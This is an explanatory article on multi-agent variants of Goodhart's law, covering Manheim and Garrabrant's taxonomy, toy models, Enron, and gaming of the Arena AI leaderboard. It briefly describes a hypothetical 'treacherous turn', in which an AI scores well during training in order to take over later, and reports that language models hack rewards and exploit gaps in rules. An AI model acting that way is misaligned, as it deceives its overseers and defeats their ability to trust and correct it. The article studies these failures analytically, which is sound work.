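# How Goodhart's law works among several agents: the subtypes of adversarial Goodhart

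## Proxies, goals and the move from one agent to several

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Donald Campbell made much the same point about schools in 1976. In a passage quoted in *What Is Campbell's Law* (Ravitch, 2012), he wrote that achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils know if teachers aim at general competence, but that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching too.

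Suppose an education authority wants children to learn. It cannot observe learning directly, so it sets a yearly test. In the first year the scores are informative, because schools where pupils know more mathematics mostly score higher. The authority then announces that it will close the schools with the lowest averages. Teachers start to drill the types of question on the test and drop subjects it leaves out, and a few cheat. Scores rise, but they now depend on drilling as well as learning, so a ten-point gap between two schools is weaker evidence of a gap in knowledge than it was in the first year.

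### Goals, metrics and who acts on them

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put this kind of story into a small formal model. A system can be in any of a set of states, s. The regulator is the party that sets a metric and selects or rewards by it. In the example this is the education authority, but it could also be a designer, a user or an AI system. The regulator's goal, G, assigns each state a number for how much the regulator really wants it. Because its knowledge is incomplete, the regulator cannot act on G(s), so it acts on a metric or proxy, M(s), which also assigns each state a number. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

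The regulator can use M for selection or for intervention, and most of the later distinctions depend on which. Selection means choosing among states that already exist. Formally, the regulator fixes a threshold c and admits every state with M(s) ≥ c, as the authority does if it picks out the schools that average more than 80 points. Intervention means changing a cause in the system. If the authority pays for a course in exam technique, it changes one of the causes of the scores, and the old link between scores and learning may no longer hold.

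An agent is a party that acts in the system the regulator measures and has goals of its own. Whether someone is a regulator or an agent depends on the case. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, and note in a footnote that this is a single-party failure only if the teacher is the regulator. If an authority will later read the grades, the teacher is an agent spoiling the authority's metric.

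The same roles apply to reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well. The score is the metric, and "reward hacking" usually means that the system finds a way to score highly that its designers did not want. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant for the link between reward hacking and Goodhart's law, then extends it to real regulations. It argues that a language model trained in a regulated setting can exploit gaps in the rules without being told to, because doing so maximises its reward.

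Three of the categories in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper need only a regulator and a system.

- **Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus random error, so a regulator that selects hard for M also selects for lucky error and gets less G than the scores suggest. How much this matters depends on the error: *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results in which, as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, further optimisation first becomes useless and then lowers G.
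- **Extremal.** Selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship fails. Either the regulator's model was too simple to hold there, or the process that generates the states really is different.
- **Causal.** The regulator intervenes and so breaks the causal link that made M informative, as the course in exam technique might. The effect goes away if the regulator only samples states with high M instead of causing M to be high.

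An agent that wants to defeat someone's metric can exploit the same three weaknesses by adding to the error, steering the system towards an extreme, or cutting a causal link.

### Garrabrant's adversarial category

Garrabrant first set out his categories in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post of 30 December 2017 on the discussion forum LessWrong. He put every breakdown that another agent causes into a single fourth category, adversarial.

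In Garrabrant's model, a regulator optimises M as a proxy for its goal G, while an agent has a different goal, W. Garrabrant treats the two goals as naturally opposed because they depend on common resources, so getting more of one tends to mean getting less of the other. If the agent learns that the regulator optimises M, it has an incentive to make the states with high M coincide with the states with high W. To the extent that it succeeds, high M no longer coincides with high G, and a regulator that keeps choosing by M is in effect choosing W.

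MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the joint paper, gives the example of aspiring NBA basketball players, who might just lie about their height. Height helps in basketball, so as long as no player knows that scouts go by stated height, the statements are mostly true and carry some information about ability. Once players know, many of the most impressive heights will come from liars, and the scouts lose that information at the top of the range, where they are looking. The liar need not wish the team any harm, because the only opposition the model requires is that he wants one of a limited number of places.

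Garrabrant's AI example is much grander. In a "treacherous turn", an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it has the power to take over. Here G is that the system does what humans want forever, M is that it does what humans want in the training cases, where it could not take over anyway, and W is whatever the system would like to do with the universe. A system with such a W does well to score highly on M, since that is how it gets into a position to pursue W. (Garrabrant offered this as an account of a hypothetical danger, not as a report of something observed.)

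He thought that adversarial Goodhart was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. He also saw that extremal Goodhart could help an adversary, who can more easily tamper with the few states where the metric is extreme than with all of them. He was gloomy about remedies. An employer can keep secret the metrics by which it judges its staff, but he did not expect secrecy to hold against a superintelligent adversary. His other idea was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have little or no control over which state is selected. For example, if the only criterion is reaching Mars as fast as possible, a plan that hides something harmful may lose to one without the extra load. He stressed that this was not a good plan and that "it is just all I have".

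Garrabrant's fourth category, adversarial Goodhart, covers cases as different as a basketball player who overstates his height by two inches and an AI system that waits for its chance. In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019), the LessWrong user grue_slinky agrees that "adversarial" is a good category to have but finds it "extremely broad compared to the others". Regressional and extremal Goodhart, and perhaps causal Goodhart, also have statistical definitions, whereas the adversarial category depends on there being an agent. Because the definitions use different terms, it is hard to show that the categories are exclusive and cover everything. This second problem was one grue_slinky had more or less accepted, but the breadth still seemed worth fixing.

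The post tentatively distinguishes some ways in which a principal who must delegate to an agent with a different goal can get the agent's incentives wrong. The highest reward may go to the wrong behaviour. Or the highest reward may be right but the incentives leading up to it wrong, as with a tax of 10% on incomes up to some level and 15% on incomes above it. If the level is 50,000 and the rate applies to the whole income, a person who earns 50,000 keeps 45,000, and a person who earns 51,000 keeps 43,350. Or the agent may find it easier to falsify the report than to do the work. The post's example is executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, who had bonuses for higher reported earnings and inflated the earnings statements.

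Manheim replied that he agreed many multi-agent failures have this principal-agent structure, but not all of them. Some are tragedies of the commons, in which the users of a shared resource collectively ruin it, and in others one agent corrupts another more directly. By then he had already divided the adversarial category twice, using two quite different principles.

### From a defeated regulator to any harmed agent

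The joint paper of March 2018 divides adversarial Goodhart by whether the regulator gives the agent an incentive. If the regulator gives none, the failure is adversarial misalignment, in which the agent knows how the regulator will select and exploits that knowledge for its own ends. If the regulator does give one, Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure a cobra effect, after a story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The effect is "normal" if the agent raises the metric by intervening on a cause that the regulator had ignored, and "non-causal" if the agent raises it by selection alone.

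"Incentive" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech or in Garrabrant's post. Manheim and Garrabrant mean that a regulator sets out to change what an agent wants, so that the agent does the regulator's optimising. An authority does this when it pays teachers a bonus for every point on the test. A scout who merely picks the tallest candidates is not trying to change what they want. The basketball player who lies to get the contract therefore has an incentive only in the everyday sense, and is most naturally read as a case of adversarial misalignment.

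Both halves of this division still involve a regulator with a metric and an agent who gets around it, which damages the regulator's goal. Manheim was uneasy with this treatment almost from the start. In the LessWrong thread announcing the paper, *New paper expanding on the Goodhart Taxonomy*, he said he was working on an extension that went much further into adversarial situations. The post that followed, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, covered only the other three categories. He later explained that he had left out multi-agent issues because they were hard and he did not understand clearly enough how they worked.

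Manheim returned to adversarial cases later in 2018. His *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* called the joint paper's account of them incomplete and said that it "focuses far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing". He listed five failures instead. He kept adversarial misalignment from the joint paper and added input spoofing and filtering, which means feeding a victim false evidence and hiding true evidence from it, and goal co-option, in which an opponent directly changes the victim's reward, labels, data or outputs. The other two failures involve no hostile agent. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state where a metric fails, though none intends it and at least one did not foresee it. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash and waste what they could have shared. Manheim hoped that the list was exhaustive and free of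 overlaps but said he was sure of neither, and he asked for help in turning it into formal models.

Cobra effects are not among the five failures listed in Manheim (2018), *Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems*, a preprint dated 26 October. Earlier that year, the joint paper had divided the whole category by the role of incentives. Manheim instead remarks at the end of the list that incentives can create or magnify any of the other failures.

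Manheim's preprint also uses poker to argue that several agents are a harder case than one. In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two hidden cards and all players share five on the table. With two players and no betting, there are about 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations. With betting, even a reduced version of the two-player game has a complexity of the order of 10¹⁸, according to a calculation by Billings and colleagues that Manheim cites. Even that figure understates the difficulty, because every bet gives the other players evidence about the hidden cards, and since everyone knows this, people also bet to mislead. A good player has to model the other players' decisions, including those they make because they are modelling him.

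Real systems are more complicated than poker. Any agent that acts among others needs a model of them as part of its model of the world, and its model of them has to be simplified. Optimising against a simplified model also causes Goodhart effects in the single-agent case. Manheim therefore attributes multi-agent failures to differences between what an agent assumes about the others and what they do. He argues that such failures can occur even when each AI system is aligned with its own goal and no designer intended the systems to conflict.

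In 2019 he published a longer version of the paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. It adds toy models of the failures and defines multi-agent failures in general as cases where an agent harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition requires neither malice nor a regulator.

For the older cases, this changes little except the labels. The joint paper's toy model of exploiting a known rule has a regulator R and an agent A, and the 2019 version uses nearly the same two equations with a victim V and an opponent O. But a victim can be any agent that optimises using an imperfect metric, such as a chess engine whose opponent steers it into the openings it plays worst, or a trader who reacts to a price movement that someone else has staged.

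The larger change is that the definition no longer requires an opponent, which was the defining feature of Garrabrant's category. An opponent is now only one possible cause of failure. In one of Manheim's examples, groups in separate regions each catch the local fish, which they can see, and at some combined level of catch the population across all the regions collapses and recovers only very slowly. There may be no regulator to defeat, and no group set out to spoil another's measure. The case still fits the definition because the others' actions leave every group worse off by its own standards. Research funding is a milder case. Scientists may all benefit from spending in every field and still put so much effort into competing for grants that less research gets done.

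The wider definition loosens the connection with Goodhart's law. In the 2019 toy model of agents who outbid each other for a resource, the agents have goals but no separate metric that diverges from them, so the waste is a Goodhart effect only in a loose sense. In the 2019 exchange with grue_slinky, Manheim said that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failure modes, caused by misaligned goals or coordination failures. In the preprint, he deliberately limited the list mostly to cases with two parties, or several individually benign ones, and left out agents that coordinate to manipulate a system.

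| Subtype | Where it comes from | Who bears the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial misalignment | Manheim and Garrabrant; kept in all of Manheim's later lists | The regulator or, in the later texts, any victim whose optimisation an opponent can predict |
| Normal cobra effect | Manheim and Garrabrant | The regulator that offered the reward |
| Non-causal cobra effect | Manheim and Garrabrant | The regulator that offered the reward |
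| Accidental steering | *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* | Any agent whose metric fails, possibly including those who did the steering |
| Coordination failure | *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* | The agents that clash, often all of them |
| Input spoofing and filtering | *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* | The victim that learns from the evidence |
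| Goal co-option | *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* | The victim whose reward, labels, data or outputs the opponent changes |

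## Exploiting a known selection rule

In adversarial misalignment, the agent acts after learning the regulator's metric but before the regulator uses it to select a state. The agent removes or promotes some of the available states to suit itself, and the regulator selects from what is left. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the case closest to Campbell's law because the agents set out to corrupt the measure. The law is the general form of Campbell's warning about school tests.

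In the 2019 paper, Manheim describes two ways an opponent can use its knowledge of a victim. It can look for cases that serve its own goal, which he illustrates with a toy model called "optimization theft", or for cases where the victim's model works badly, which he illustrates with one called "goal poisoning". The knowledge is often easy to get, since many selection rules are public. For machine-learning systems, Manheim points to techniques that Tramèr and colleagues explored for "stealing" a model by querying it. He expects simple agents to suffer most, because opponents that model them more accurately will manipulate them.

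### The Campbell's law model

The toy model of optimization theft, which Manheim and Garrabrant had labelled "Campbell's law" in 2018, has two equations. With R for the regulator and A for the agent, they are:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

X is the part of the regulator's metric, M_R, that is not the regulator's goal. It may be random error or something stable that the regulator happens to reward. The agent chooses its own metric, M_A, after seeing M_R, and then favours states where M_A is high.

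Suppose an employer hires by interview score, which is the sum of a candidate's ability (G_R) and charm (X). A recruitment agency draws up the shortlist and wants the job to go to someone who took its training course. Let G_A be +1 for a trainee and −1 for an outsider, and let X be +1 for a charming candidate and −1 for a dull one. The four resulting types of candidate are equally common and, on average, equally able.

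| Candidate | G_A | X | G_A · X | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charming trainee | +1 | +1 | +1 | The agency keeps them and the employer hires them |
| Dull trainee | +1 | −1 | −1 | The agency drops them |
| Charming outsider | −1 | +1 | −1 | The agency drops them |
| Dull outsider | −1 | −1 | +1 | The agency keeps them and the employer passes them over |

If the agency does nothing, the employer hires a charming candidate, who is equally likely to be a trainee or an outsider, so the average G_A of the person hired is 0. If the agency drops everyone for whom G_A · X is −1, the shortlist contains charming trainees and dull outsiders. Half of them are still trainees, so the list looks fair. The employer picks a charming candidate as before, but now every charming candidate is a trainee, so the average G_A of the person hired is +1.

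All of the agency's gain comes from the employer's choice. If the employer drew a name from the shortlist at random, the agency would be back at 0, and if the employer preferred dull candidates, a trainee would never get the job. Manheim calls the opponent's metric "a purely parasitic choice" because it does not predict the opponent's goal until the victim selects.

The agency in this example only chooses among existing candidates. It could get a similar result by intervening, for instance by coaching its trainees to be charming. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this possibility in a footnote and doubt that the difference between selection and intervention is critical here.

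### When the regulator loses

Manheim and Garrabrant add a claim about correlation. If X follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they write, G_A and M_A have zero correlation over the full set of states and a positive one among the states that the regulator selects. The 2019 paper repeats this. It is true of the four types above, where charm averages zero. In general, if G_A and X are independent,

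Cov(G_A, M_A) = μ · Var(G_A),

which is zero only if μ = 0 or G_A never varies.

If charm takes the values 1 and 3 instead of −1 and +1, the products are 1 and 3 for trainees and −1 and −3 for outsiders, and the correlation between G_A and M_A is about 0.89. An agency that keeps the positive products then keeps every trainee and nobody else. It achieves its goal before the employer selects anyone, and anybody who looks at the shortlist can see what it did. The agency can hide this again by measuring charm from its average μ, so that M_A = G_A · (X − μ). The mechanism therefore still works, but the claim needs the extra condition.

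They also write that the agent's selection makes the metric less useful for the regulator's original goal, but the equations alone do not imply this. In the hiring example, the employer would have hired someone charming anyway, and a charming trainee is on average as able as a charming outsider. The selection hurts the charming outsiders, but the employer's only loss is having fewer people to choose from.

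The employer does lose if the agency's goal opposes its own. Suppose the agency works for a competitor and wants the firm to hire badly, so that G_A = −G_R, and suppose ability is also +1 or −1. Without interference, the employer hires the able and charming candidate, who scores 2. The agency drops that candidate, along with the one who is neither able nor charming, because G_A · X is −1 for both. The remaining two, one able but dull and the other charming but incompetent, both score 0. The employer can't use the score to choose between them, and the average ability of the person hired falls from +1 to 0. If charm counted for 10% more than ability in the score, the employer would always hire the incompetent candidate.

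A filter that widens the spread of X can also do harm, even if nobody wants the employer to fail. Suppose that ability and charm both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. If the agency drops only the negative products, the distribution of charm stays as it was. If it keeps only products of at least 1, the shortlist consists of very charming trainees and very dull outsiders, and the variance of charm rises from 1 to about 2.5. The correlation between interview score and ability falls from about 0.71 to 0.53. An employer that takes the better-scoring half of the list gets an average ability of about 0.28, against 0.56 without the agency's filter. (A very selective employer escapes this particular loss, because everyone near the top of the list is charming and ability does more to separate them.)

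### Goal poisoning

In goal poisoning, the opponent starts out wanting the true value x to be low, while the victim wants it to be high. The victim cannot see x and relies on a measured value X, which is normally distributed around x with a spread that grows with y, another feature of the option. The opponent sees both X and y and steers the victim towards cases where y is large, which makes the measurement noisy. In Manheim's version, the opponent also favours cases where X is small. It does not need to falsify any measurement.

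The damage comes from regressional Goodhart, except that an opponent now influences how much error there is. Take 100 options whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the victim pick the one with the highest measured value. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. If the noise has standard deviation s, the option that wins has an expected true value of

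2.51 / √(1 + s²).

This is about 2.24 with s = 0.5 and about 0.79 with s = 3, so the opponent has removed most of the value of the victim's search without making any option worse.

The average winning score moves in the opposite direction, from about 2.80 when s = 0.5 to about 7.93 when s = 3. A victim that judges its success by the metric will therefore think it is doing far better than before, even though it is getting about a third as much.

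The opponent doesn't have to remove the precise options either. It can just add noisy ones, for example so that the pool has 50 options with s = 0.5 and 50 with s = 3. The highest score will then almost always belong to a noisy option, whose true value averages about 0.71, compared with about 2.01 for the best-scoring precise option. A victim that knows how noisy each measurement is can defend itself here by dividing each measured value by 1 + s², which gives the option's expected true value, and choosing the highest result. It will then nearly always choose a precise option. In Manheim's model, though, the victim's metric is X alone, so it doesn't make this correction. And if every option is equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged and only gives the victim a more realistic estimate of what it is getting.

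### Enron and the electricity market

Manheim's real-world example of a known optimisation rule is the electricity market. Some grids run "smart markets", in which a linear optimisation program sets producers' output and prices by known criteria. An owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance to control which of them are available when the program runs. The program then optimises over what is left and sets prices that favour the owner. As in the hiring example, the agent limits the options before the regulator chooses among them.

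Manheim writes that this happened legally in the case of Enron, the American energy company, but at least one shutdown is hard to accept as legal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging*, Enron traders planned on 16 January 2001 to take an Enron-controlled plant in Las Vegas off line the next day. One of them asked an employee there to "come up with a reason to go down". The Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *New evidence* adds that he told the employee not to take notes. On the day of the shutdown, rolling blackouts hit an estimated one million customers in California, and the US energy secretary had ordered generators to send their power to the state. The paper describes the shutdown as a direct violation of that order.

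The plant was small, at about 50 megawatts, but the business publication CFO reports that its shutdown made an already tight market tighter and raised prices. CBS News took the tapes as confirmation that Enron had shut plants down to cause the crisis and profit from it. In 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission revoked Enron's authority to sell wholesale power at market rates, after ruling that the company had manipulated California's markets.

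An owner may well be able to profit legally by timing real maintenance, and Manheim may have meant only that. The Las Vegas case also involves false evidence, because the trader wanted a pretext. Another difference from the toy model is that taking a plant off line makes electricity scarcer whatever metric the grid operator uses, whereas the recruitment agency acted only through the employer's scoring. Knowing the rule still helps the owner, who can work out in advance how a given shortage will affect prices.

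### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have a selection rule of their own to exploit. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model j a quality R_j and assumes that j beats k with probability

exp(R_j) / (exp(R_j) + exp(R_k)).

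The site then ranks the models by their estimated quality. The ranking influences customers and investors, so developers care about it a great deal. The site does not pay developers for a high rank. This makes the case adversarial misalignment under Manheim and Garrabrant's narrow sense of "incentive", although one can ask whether any rule with such consequences is also an incentive.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the site using data on about two million votes and 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They found that some developers were testing many variants of a model in private and publishing only the best. Between January and March 2025 they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.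 Adding the site's separate leaderboard for vision brought Meta's total to 43. They saw none from academic laboratories. (The abstract of the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider".)

The highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than a single score, even if all the variants are equally good. In the Campbell's law model, G_A is positive for all of a developer's own models, so keeping the variants with the highest G_A · X means keeping those with the highest X. A competitor that enters only one model gets an average X. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models and showed how the weaker family can overtake the stronger this way. People who choose by the leaderboard then get a worse model, although the developer never wanted them to choose badly.

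The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and at about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depended on a variance that Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is partly right, because if variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real and only the rest is misleading.

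Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the live site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the best of many scores exploits that noise. The intervals are roughly ±21 points, and if they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. The error shrinks as votes accumulate, so this estimate is compatible with LMArena's lower figure.

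Even 11 points can matter when models are rated this closely. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model on Arena beat the 20th only 58% of the time. On the usual Elo scale, that is a gap of about 56 points. If the models in between were evenly spaced, 11 points would equal nearly four places in the ranking.

Hays and colleagues study a related trick that needs no private testing, in which a developer openly enters several copies of the same model. If n developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/n chance of coming first. A developer that enters k copies raises its chance to k/(k + n − 1), so with ten developers, five copies raise it from 10% to about 36%. In simulations that treated Arena's published scores of 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities, a single extra copy moved some models up seven or more places.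 The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called "You-Rank-We-Rank", in which each developer ranks its own models in advance. The site then lowers every model's score to the lowest score among that model and those its developer ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies of a model, the lower-ranked copy cannot outscore the other, so the extra copy no longer gives the developer another chance at a high score. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough votes and enough models, a developer can gain very little by entering copies. But the rule can give developers a reason to misreport their rankings. A developer that mainly wants to win among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may rank its open model above a slightly better closed one so that an unlucky score for the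 closed model does not lower the open model's score.

X, which so far has been luck, can also be a lasting difference between what voters like and what makes a model useful, and developers can train for that difference. Private variants help them do so because each one collects more of users' prompts. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge, so the result does not establish an equal gain on the live site.

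Meta's entry is a more direct example. LMArena wrote in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that its "experimental" Llama 4 model was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

The operators have since changed several rules. In their reply to Singh and colleagues, they promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The policy that LMArena published on 8 September 2025 applies more broadly, to any model that a developer has tested anonymously before release, but requires only "enough" fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the "preliminary" tag appeared ten days later. The policy of 30 April 2026 keeps the tag and adds a rule for models that are on the site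 before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it turns out to be different.

Hays and colleagues point out that developers gain nothing from lucky scores in private tests if the public ranking uses only votes collected after release. The 2026 policy does not specify whether Arena removes the earlier votes from the score. If they stay in, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about three-fifths of the original bias. Arena also still lets developers test multiple variants privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to set a strict limit, such as three at a time, and to publish every score. New votes cannot correct the ranking if a developer chose a variant because voters like its style, since the next voters will probably like it too.

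## Cobra effects and rewarded cheating

In a cobra effect, the regulator pays a reward, and the agents find a way to collect it without delivering what the regulator wanted. Arena, by contrast, doesn't pay developers for high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant take the name from the story of the Indian cobra breeders, which they call "supposed", and they are right to be cautious.

### The bounty stories

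The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) sets the cobra story in Delhi, but calls it apocryphal and finds little historical evidence for it. The fullest attempt to trace the story, Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, follows it through newspapers and government archives. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, began paying two annas for every poisonous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. That May the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. The Morning Advertiser reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money, but doubted it because the province had so much scrubland that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

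In 1877 the government of Bombay argued against raising its rewards for snakes because this would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no case. When it asked the Bombay Natural History Society ten years later, the society's secretary replied that breeding in confinement was "highly improbable". He thought the rumour came from people who picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched to claim the reward if the young were poisonous, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

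The cobra effect is the best-known example of a perverse incentive, but the Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. The society is a conservation group that wants people to stop using the term, and the lack of records does not prove that nobody bred cobras.

Hanoi is a more reliable example. The historian Michael Vann, who researched it for two decades in French and Vietnamese collections, told the story to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In 1902 the French authorities feared that plague would arrive from southern China, and rats had infested the city's new sewers. The sewer workers refused to hunt them, so in April the city offered a few cents for each rat's tail brought to a police station. The daily count rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once passed 20,000. After three months the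 authorities discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Others were smuggling in rats from all over Tonkin, the region around the city.

### One equation for two effects

Let G_A0 be the agent's goal before the regulator offers a reward, and G_AR its goal afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant write

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

where M_R is the regulator's metric. The regulator's own goal, G_R, does not appear. The agent compares the ways of raising M_R by what each costs it in terms of G_A0. Whether a given way also serves the regulator matters to the agent only if it cared about that already, as a conscientious teacher does.

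The equation adds the metric at full weight, but a regulator can choose how much to pay. Suppose a teacher minds falsifying a pupil's score as much as losing £200. This teacher will be tempted by a bonus of £300 but not by one of £100. A larger reward therefore produces more honest effort but also makes more kinds of cheating worthwhile.

The paper uses the same equation to model the normal and the non-causal cobra effects. Because the incentive is identical, the two differ only in whether the agent then changes an ignored cause (normal) or merely selects (non-causal).

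All the Hanoi schemes were of the normal kind. The authorities assumed that each tail came from a dead rat that had lived in the city. Rat farmers increased the number of rats born, which the authorities had taken as given. People who cut the tails off live rats broke the connection between a tail and a death. The smugglers used a supply of rats that the authorities had overlooked. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model uses an ignored extra cause of the metric, but they allow for this variety by adding that the agent can use any of the causal routes by which a regulator might spoil its own metric.

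### The same score by selection and by intervention

How much of the goal the regulator gets depends on how the agent raises the metric. Suppose the metric is the goal plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The metric then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so an agent that picks the best of 100 states by the metric scores about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55 on average. Goal and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of any high score comes from the goal, which gives the regulator about 1.77.

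Another agent picks a state at random and raises an ignored cause of the metric by 3.55. It reports the same score, but the regulator gains nothing.

| What the agent does | Average metric | Average goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes a state at random | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the best of 100 states | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Takes a state at random and raises the ignored cause by 3.55 | 3.55 | 0 |
| Picks the best of 100 and raises the ignored cause by 3.55 | 7.09 | 1.77 |

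A regulator who still trusts the old relationship will infer from the last agent's score of 7.09 that the goal is at about 3.55, twice its actual value. An agent using selection would have to search through about two million states to reach that score. The agent who intervenes only has to push the ignored cause further, as the Hanoi rat farmers could by keeping more rats.

In this example, the non-causal cheat leaves the regulator better off than if the agent had not selected at all, though the regulator gains less than it expected. There is still a Goodhart effect in the paper's sense, because the correlation between metric and goal falls from about 0.71 over all states to about 0.30 among the top 1% by metric.

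This depends on the normal distributions. Suppose that one state in 100 has a fault that adds 10 to its metric and nothing to its goal, for example a class that has seen the exam paper. An agent that picks the best of 10 states usually finds no faulty one, and the goal averages about 0.99. With 100 states to choose from, it finds at least one faulty state 63% of the time and always prefers it. The average metric rises from about 2.9 to about 7.9, while the average goal falls to about 0.77. (With 1,000 states the goal recovers to about 1.1, because the agent can then choose the best among several faulty ones. If the error is truly heavy-tailed, so that a wider search keeps turning up much larger errors, there is no such recovery and the average goal sinks back towards 0.)

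Selection can also do worse than chance if the relationship between the score and the goal changes at high scores. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal equals M + x when the score M is at most a, and M + y when M is above a. With x = 0, y = −5 and a = 3, a state that scores 2.9 is worth 2.9 to the regulator and a state that scores 3.5 is worth −1.5. The reward still rises across the boundary, so the agent has an incentive to cross it. A regulator that had seen only scores below 3 would have no sign of the drop in its data.

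### A school that enters only its strong pupils

The joint paper gives no concrete example of a non-causal cobra effect, and a reader who had trouble picturing one asked for an example when the paper came out. A school that chooses which students take the exam is one example.

Suppose an education authority pays schools by their average exam score. Pupils' knowledge has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does the error in any one exam. A school holds a mock exam and enters only the pupils who scored in the top half for the real one. These pupils know more than average, though less than their mock results suggest, and they average about 0.56 in the real exam, compared with 0 if every pupil had sat it. The school has raised its average without teaching pupils anything more or tampering with exam papers or marks.

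A university that admits only the pupils who sat the exam would get the benefit suggested by the best-of-100 calculation, because it can ignore the rest. The authority does not, because it is responsible for all the pupils, and their average knowledge is still 0. The authority may also lose by acting on the scores. If a neighbouring school's pupils are better by 0.5 on average and it enters all of them, it scores only 0.5. An authority that closes the school with the lower average score would then close the one with the better pupils.

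Whether this case is a normal cobra effect depends on what one counts as a state. If the states are pupils with their knowledge and their scores, the school has only selected among them, and the case is not a normal cobra effect. One could argue that it is, because the entry list is also a cause of the average, and the authority ignored it.

"Best-of-n" sampling is an exact counterpart in AI development. A model writes n answers to a question, and a program submits the one that a scoring model rates highest. The program changes neither the answers nor the scoring. Whether the user gains depends on how the scoring model's errors are distributed, as in the calculation above.

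### Separating gaming from improvement

Rewards can also work. A pupil who studies because of an exam responds to an incentive just as much as one who cheats. Strategic classification, a field of computer science, studies people who change their behaviour in response to a published decision rule. Much of its early work treated every such change as an attack on the rule. Later work looks for rules that encourage real improvement.

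Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a class graded on a test and homework. A student divides a fixed amount of effort among cheating on the test, copying the homework and studying. Cheating raises only the test score, copying raises only the homework score, and studying raises both. The teacher sees the scores but not the effort, and can only choose how much each score counts toward the final grade.

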